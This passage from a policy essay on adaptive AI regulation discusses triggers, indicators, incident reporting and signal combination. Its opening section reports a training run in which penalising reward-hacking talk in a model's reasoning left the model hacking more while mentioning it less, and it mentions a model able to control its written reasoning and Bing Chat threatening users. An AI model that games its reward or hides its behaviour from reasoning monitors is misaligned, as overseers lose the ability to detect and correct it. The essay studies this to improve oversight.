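*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an unusually clear example from Google's training of AI models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. During training, a model may find a shortcut that earns a high grade without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

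*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Wording about reward hacking in the written reasoning | Fell 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Rose 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

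The problem had probably grown by about a quarter, but anyone who counted only the wording would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the wording stayed about as common throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in wording.

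An indicator can also be unreliable without anyone knowing. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody noticed when it came out because the test for this ability did not exist yet.

Some of this also applies to company reporting. When a regulator punishes the visible sign of a problem, a company can avoid punishment by removing the sign, which is often cheaper than fixing the problem. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's e-mail about a design flaw could help the other side in a lawsuit. A company that follows this advice will document fewer dangers without reducing them. The FAA received no reports from pilots in 1975 for a similar reason.

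We can't use the size of the effect in a single small training run to predict how much companies would hide incidents or work around a trigger. Training adjusts a model many times towards whatever earns a better grade, without anyone deciding to hide anything. People in a company may know that concealment is illegal, and any of them can tell a journalist or a prosecutor. The law can also punish silence more heavily than the incident itself, so that honest reporting is the safer choice. But a company can prepare for a trigger in advance by lobbying over the definition of an incident, postponing a test until after the reporting date, or splitting one product into two that each stay below the limit.

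Google could detect the silent hacks because it had a second measurement, the solutions themselves, to compare with what the model wrote. A regulator also needs a second measurement. It could audit a random sample of a developer's logs and compare the results with what the developer reported, or it could track some indicators that carry no penalty and check whether they diverge from those that do.

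The EU's AI Act relies heavily on companies for its evidence. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) traces how information would move from the companies that build and use AI systems, through national authorities and advisory bodies, to the European Commission. It proposes technical sandboxes, which are testing environments that measure properties such as accuracy, security and bias consistently, so that results from different companies can be compared. This would greatly reduce the problem of noisy data. It would help less with dishonest data if a company assessed itself, because the company could still choose which version of a system to test. Companies are also wary of testing alongside regulators, since a sandbox under the AI Act may not protect them from penalties under other laws, such as those on medical devices.

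Even moderate manipulation would make the alarms less reliable. If companies suppressed two-fifths of the correct alarms in the earlier single-signal example while the false ones continued, the hit rate would fall from 75% to 45%, and the share of alarms that were correct would fall from 29% to 20%. The chance that a rule was outdated when no alarm had sounded would rise from about 3% to 7%.

### Agreeing before the event

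Karnofsky argued that a sceptic can accept an if-then commitment without giving up much. But legislatures often agree most easily after a disaster, as Congress did after the Firestone recall.

Disasters make it easier to agree that something must be done, but not to choose good rules. Legislators tend to write rules to prevent the accident they have just seen, and by then people have been hurt. The companies involved also know what a new rule would cost them, so they have more reason to fight it.

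An early agreement can hide a disagreement, though. Two sides may accept the same trigger because one expects it to fire and the other expects it never to. They will then argue over the measurement as soon as the result is close to the threshold. An agreement is more likely to last if it specifies who will measure, what method they will use, and what happens if the result is unclear.

### The dispute over evidence

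How early regulators should bind themselves depends partly on how much evidence a government should want before it acts. This question was disputed publicly in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and follow them. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed it, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models had caused mass casualties. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep the existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems.

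Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more moderate position in an article that Casper and colleagues quote, reserving the high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. There is a good case for this, because if a rule is written too early, companies may have to comply with requirements based on a mistaken idea of the technology. The AI Act's first draft made such a mistake when it assumed that every system had an intended purpose.

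Casper and colleagues answer that a high standard of proof isn't neutral, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much easier to study than others. Developers can readily find a model's openly insulting statements about a group, but subtler bias in how it describes people often remains after they correct the model. And there is no record of an unprecedented harm until it happens.

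They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped his company delay regulation, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, since the comparison shows that an industry can misuse a demand for evidence, not that every such demand is wrong. By 1965, when a doctor told Congress to wait, many studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer. The evidence about catastrophic harm from AI in 2024 was much thinner.

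The more useful argument from Casper and colleagues rests on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation limits how they work, for example by making them register a model, document its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, and in February 2025 they found that only one of seven jurisdictions, the EU, had enacted a duty to report incidents.

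One objection is that process rules lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence is supposed to work. They are less convincing when they call the burden of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, because reports also take up the regulator's time. NHTSA had the trooper's account of the ignition switch for years without acting on it.

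Triggers offer both sides most of what they want. Companies start measuring now, and heavier duties apply only once the measurements justify them. Bommasani's group had itself proposed a blueprint that would match conditions in society to policy responses, and Transformer noted that this closely resembled an if-then commitment. People still have to decide how much evidence is enough, but a trigger makes them decide before they know the result. Those who demand evidence but can't name any finding that would change their minds probably hold their position for some other reason.

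The Transformer article stops short of fixing particular triggers in law, which it considered premature in 2024 because nobody knew well enough which capabilities to look for or how to test for them. That is a good reason not to write detailed safeguards into an automatic trigger, but a weaker reason to avoid a review trigger, since reviewers can decide what to do based on what is known when it fires.

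### Whether governments keep their commitments

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after less than three years, and the EPA has missed many of its air-quality deadlines. A legislature can abandon a commitment more easily than either, because it can repeal its own laws. The British Parliament can repeal any earlier Act by a simple majority. In the United States, Congress can repeal a statute if the president signs the bill or two-thirds of each house vote to override a veto.

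Legislators can override a trigger they adopted in advance when its effects become painful. In 1997 the US Congress adopted a formula that reduced doctors' fees under Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, whenever spending on doctors' services exceeded a target. The formula cut fees in 2002. Congress then passed 17 laws to prevent further cuts, and repealed the formula in 2015.

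But these laws did require Congress to act, repeatedly and in public. A commitment can often do no more than make officials vote or give reasons. A trigger that nobody could repeal would be dangerous anyway, because its own assumptions could become outdated.

Constitutions also limit who may operate a trigger. In 1985 Congress required automatic spending cuts whenever the federal deficit exceeded a yearly target. The Supreme Court struck down this mechanism in 1986 because it gave the final say on the cuts to the head of GAO, whom Congress could remove. In 1987 Congress gave the job to the White House budget office and relaxed the targets, which it replaced with other budget rules in 1990. GAO could therefore probably measure an AI indicator and report it to Congress, but an executive branch official would have to decide that a new duty had begun.

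Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law under this test since 1935, and it upheld a broad delegation in 2025. A 2022 ruling is probably a bigger obstacle, because it requires clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political significance. A clause that told a department to update its AI rules as technology advanced would therefore be riskier than one that specified which signal, at what level, would trigger which new duty.

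EU law sets a different limit. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets legislators authorise the Commission to amend only the "non-essential" parts of a law, and requires them to define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power. A trigger could let the Commission change the AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but not replace the Act's purpose-based categories. Legislators could avoid this limit by writing the replacement into the law themselves, to take effect when the trigger is met, but only if they already knew what it should be. A law's most basic faults are therefore the hardest to fix with a trigger, because the remedy is rarely known in advance.

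A trigger could also prompt revisions so readily that companies cannot plan. Investors value stable rules, and Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite surveys in which uncertainty about the AI Act made companies hesitate to invest. But a rule without a trigger can change too, as the Act's high-risk duties did days before they were due to begin. A published indicator at least lets companies see a change approaching. If the indicator has stood at 40% of its trigger level for two years, a company can plan with some confidence. A minimum notice period, with an exception for emergencies, would also help.

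### Whether a prompt review improves the rule

The last premise has the weakest evidence, because McCray and colleagues did not compare the adaptive rules they studied with unreviewed ones. A hasty review can also lead officials to replace a decent rule with a worse one, especially if an alarming event has just put them under pressure.

American administrative law gives agencies another reason to review their rules badly. *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management* (Craig and Ruhl 2014) explains that an agency must predict a rule's effects in detail, take public comments and then defend the rule in court, where judges examine its reasoning closely. This encourages agencies to put everything they can think of into one enormous decision and "then never look back", since reopening the rule risks repeating the whole process. A trigger would force the agency to hold a review, but the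 agency would still have a strong incentive to conclude that nothing needed to change.

Craig and Ruhl propose a separate procedure for decisions that an agency expects to revise. The agency would begin with a plan that set goals, standards and a monitoring programme. It could then adjust its measures within that plan as results came in, with provision for emergencies, and would conduct a fuller review at fixed points. Public participation and judicial review would remain, but not every small adjustment would be subject to them in full. Craig and Ruhl don't recommend this for all or even most agency decisions. The procedure suits cases where the agency can measure results and change course, so a compute threshold would probably be a better candidate than a ban on a type of AI system.

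Committing to review triggers in advance improves the odds of a better rule but doesn't guarantee one. The agency would already have data on the rule when an alarm arose, so it could make a small correction without rewriting the whole rule. A legislature could also guard against haste by requiring reviewers to publish the evidence both for keeping the old rule and for changing it.

### Review or automatic change

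A review trigger risks delay, while an automatic trigger risks changing sound rules. Which is cheaper depends on what each mistake costs.

Let *p* be the share of alarms that are right. A review costs *R* and takes *m* months, and each month of delay under an outdated rule costs *D*. Wrongly changing a sound rule costs *F* before someone reverses it. The automatic trigger is cheaper on average if

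(1 − *p*)*F* < *R* + *pmD*

Suppose a review costs $2 million and takes a year, while a mistaken change costs $100 million. With the single signal, 29% of alarms are right, so mistaken changes under the automatic trigger cost an average of about $71 million per alarm. The trigger is worth using only if delay costs more than about $19 million a month. This estimate favors the automatic trigger, because it assumes that the new duty written in advance is the right one.

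The best choice therefore depends on the duty as well as the signal. If a mistake would cost only $5 million, perhaps because the trigger required just six months of extra testing, the automatic version would be better once delay cost about $430,000 a month. A legislature can also use both approaches. An alarm could automatically start extra testing and reporting, which are cheap and easy to reverse, along with a review of whether to impose stricter duties. The tests and reports would give the reviewers new evidence during the review.

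For a catastrophe, *D* may be so large that even a poor signal justifies an immediate change. But *F* can also be very large if the change means shutting down a system that hospitals use, so the possibility of catastrophe doesn't always justify automatic action.

### Two signals out of three

A regulator can reduce false alarms by combining signals. Suppose it has three signals, each with a 75% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, and acts only when at least two fire. Suppose also that the signals are independent, so an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely.

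For an outdated rule, the chance that exactly two of the three indicators fire is 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, or 42%, and the chance that all three fire is 0.75³, also 42%, so the combined hit rate is 84%. For a sound rule, the chance that at least two fire is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. If one rule in ten is outdated, 47% of the alarms are for outdated rules.

| Condition for an alarm | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
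|---|---|---|---|
| One signal used alone | 75% | 20% | 29% |
| Any of three | 98% | 49% | 18% |
| Two of three | 84% | 10% | 47% |
| All three | 42% | 0.8% | 85% |

In every column, requiring two of three signals does better than relying on a single signal. Among 200 rules, it would catch about 17 of the 20 outdated ones instead of 15, and raise about 19 false alarms instead of 36. In the cost example with the $100 million mistake, an automatic trigger would become worthwhile at about $9 million a month instead of $19 million.

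Waiting for a second signal gives the regulator less warning. If the three signals would appear 30, 18 and 6 months before a rule failed, an alarm that needs two of them would come 18 months ahead, compared with 30 for the earliest signal alone.

The signals are also unlikely to be independent. A widely reported incident can make companies search their files, report more near misses and test their models harder in the same month, so three indicators would jump because of one event. Suppose that for some share of the rules, all three signals share a cause and fire together or not at all, while for the rest they are independent.

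| Share of rules for which the signals move as one | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 10% | 47% |
| A quarter | 82% | 13% | 42% |
| Half | 80% | 15% | 37% |
| All | 75% | 20% | 29% |

When the signals always move together, the regulator takes three measurements but learns no more than it would from one. The stricter design, which requires all three signals to fire, is affected even more. If the signals move together for half the rules, its share of correct alarms falls from 85% to 38%.

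So it matters more that the signals have different sources than that there are many of them. To check the assumption that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations are not dangerous, a regulator could use these three:

- government testers find a dangerous capability in a sample of models below the threshold
- independent researchers estimate that the computation needed for a fixed level of ability has fallen tenfold
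- victims of cyberattacks report that attackers used models below the threshold in more than a set share of cases

None of these comes from the developers, so a company would find it hard to manipulate two at once. They could still share an error. If the testers and the researchers used the same questions, and those questions had leaked into models' training data, one leak would set off both triggers. Using separate questions would prevent that.

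The law also has to specify what happens when a measurement is missing, as when the Trump administration stopped the youth tobacco survey in 2025. If a review requires two of three signals to fire and one is missing, both of the others must fire, and the hit rate falls from 84% to 56%. Anyone who wanted fewer reviews could then cut the budget for one of the measurements. Counting a missing measurement as an alarm would raise the hit rate to 94%, but the false-alarm rate would rise to 36%, so officials who disliked needless reviews would have a reason to keep collecting the data.

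Requiring several signals to agree before starting a review is meant for noisy measurements, which are often wrong individually. A confirmed event that contradicts a rule's assumption, such as OpenAI's July incident, should be able to start a review on its own.
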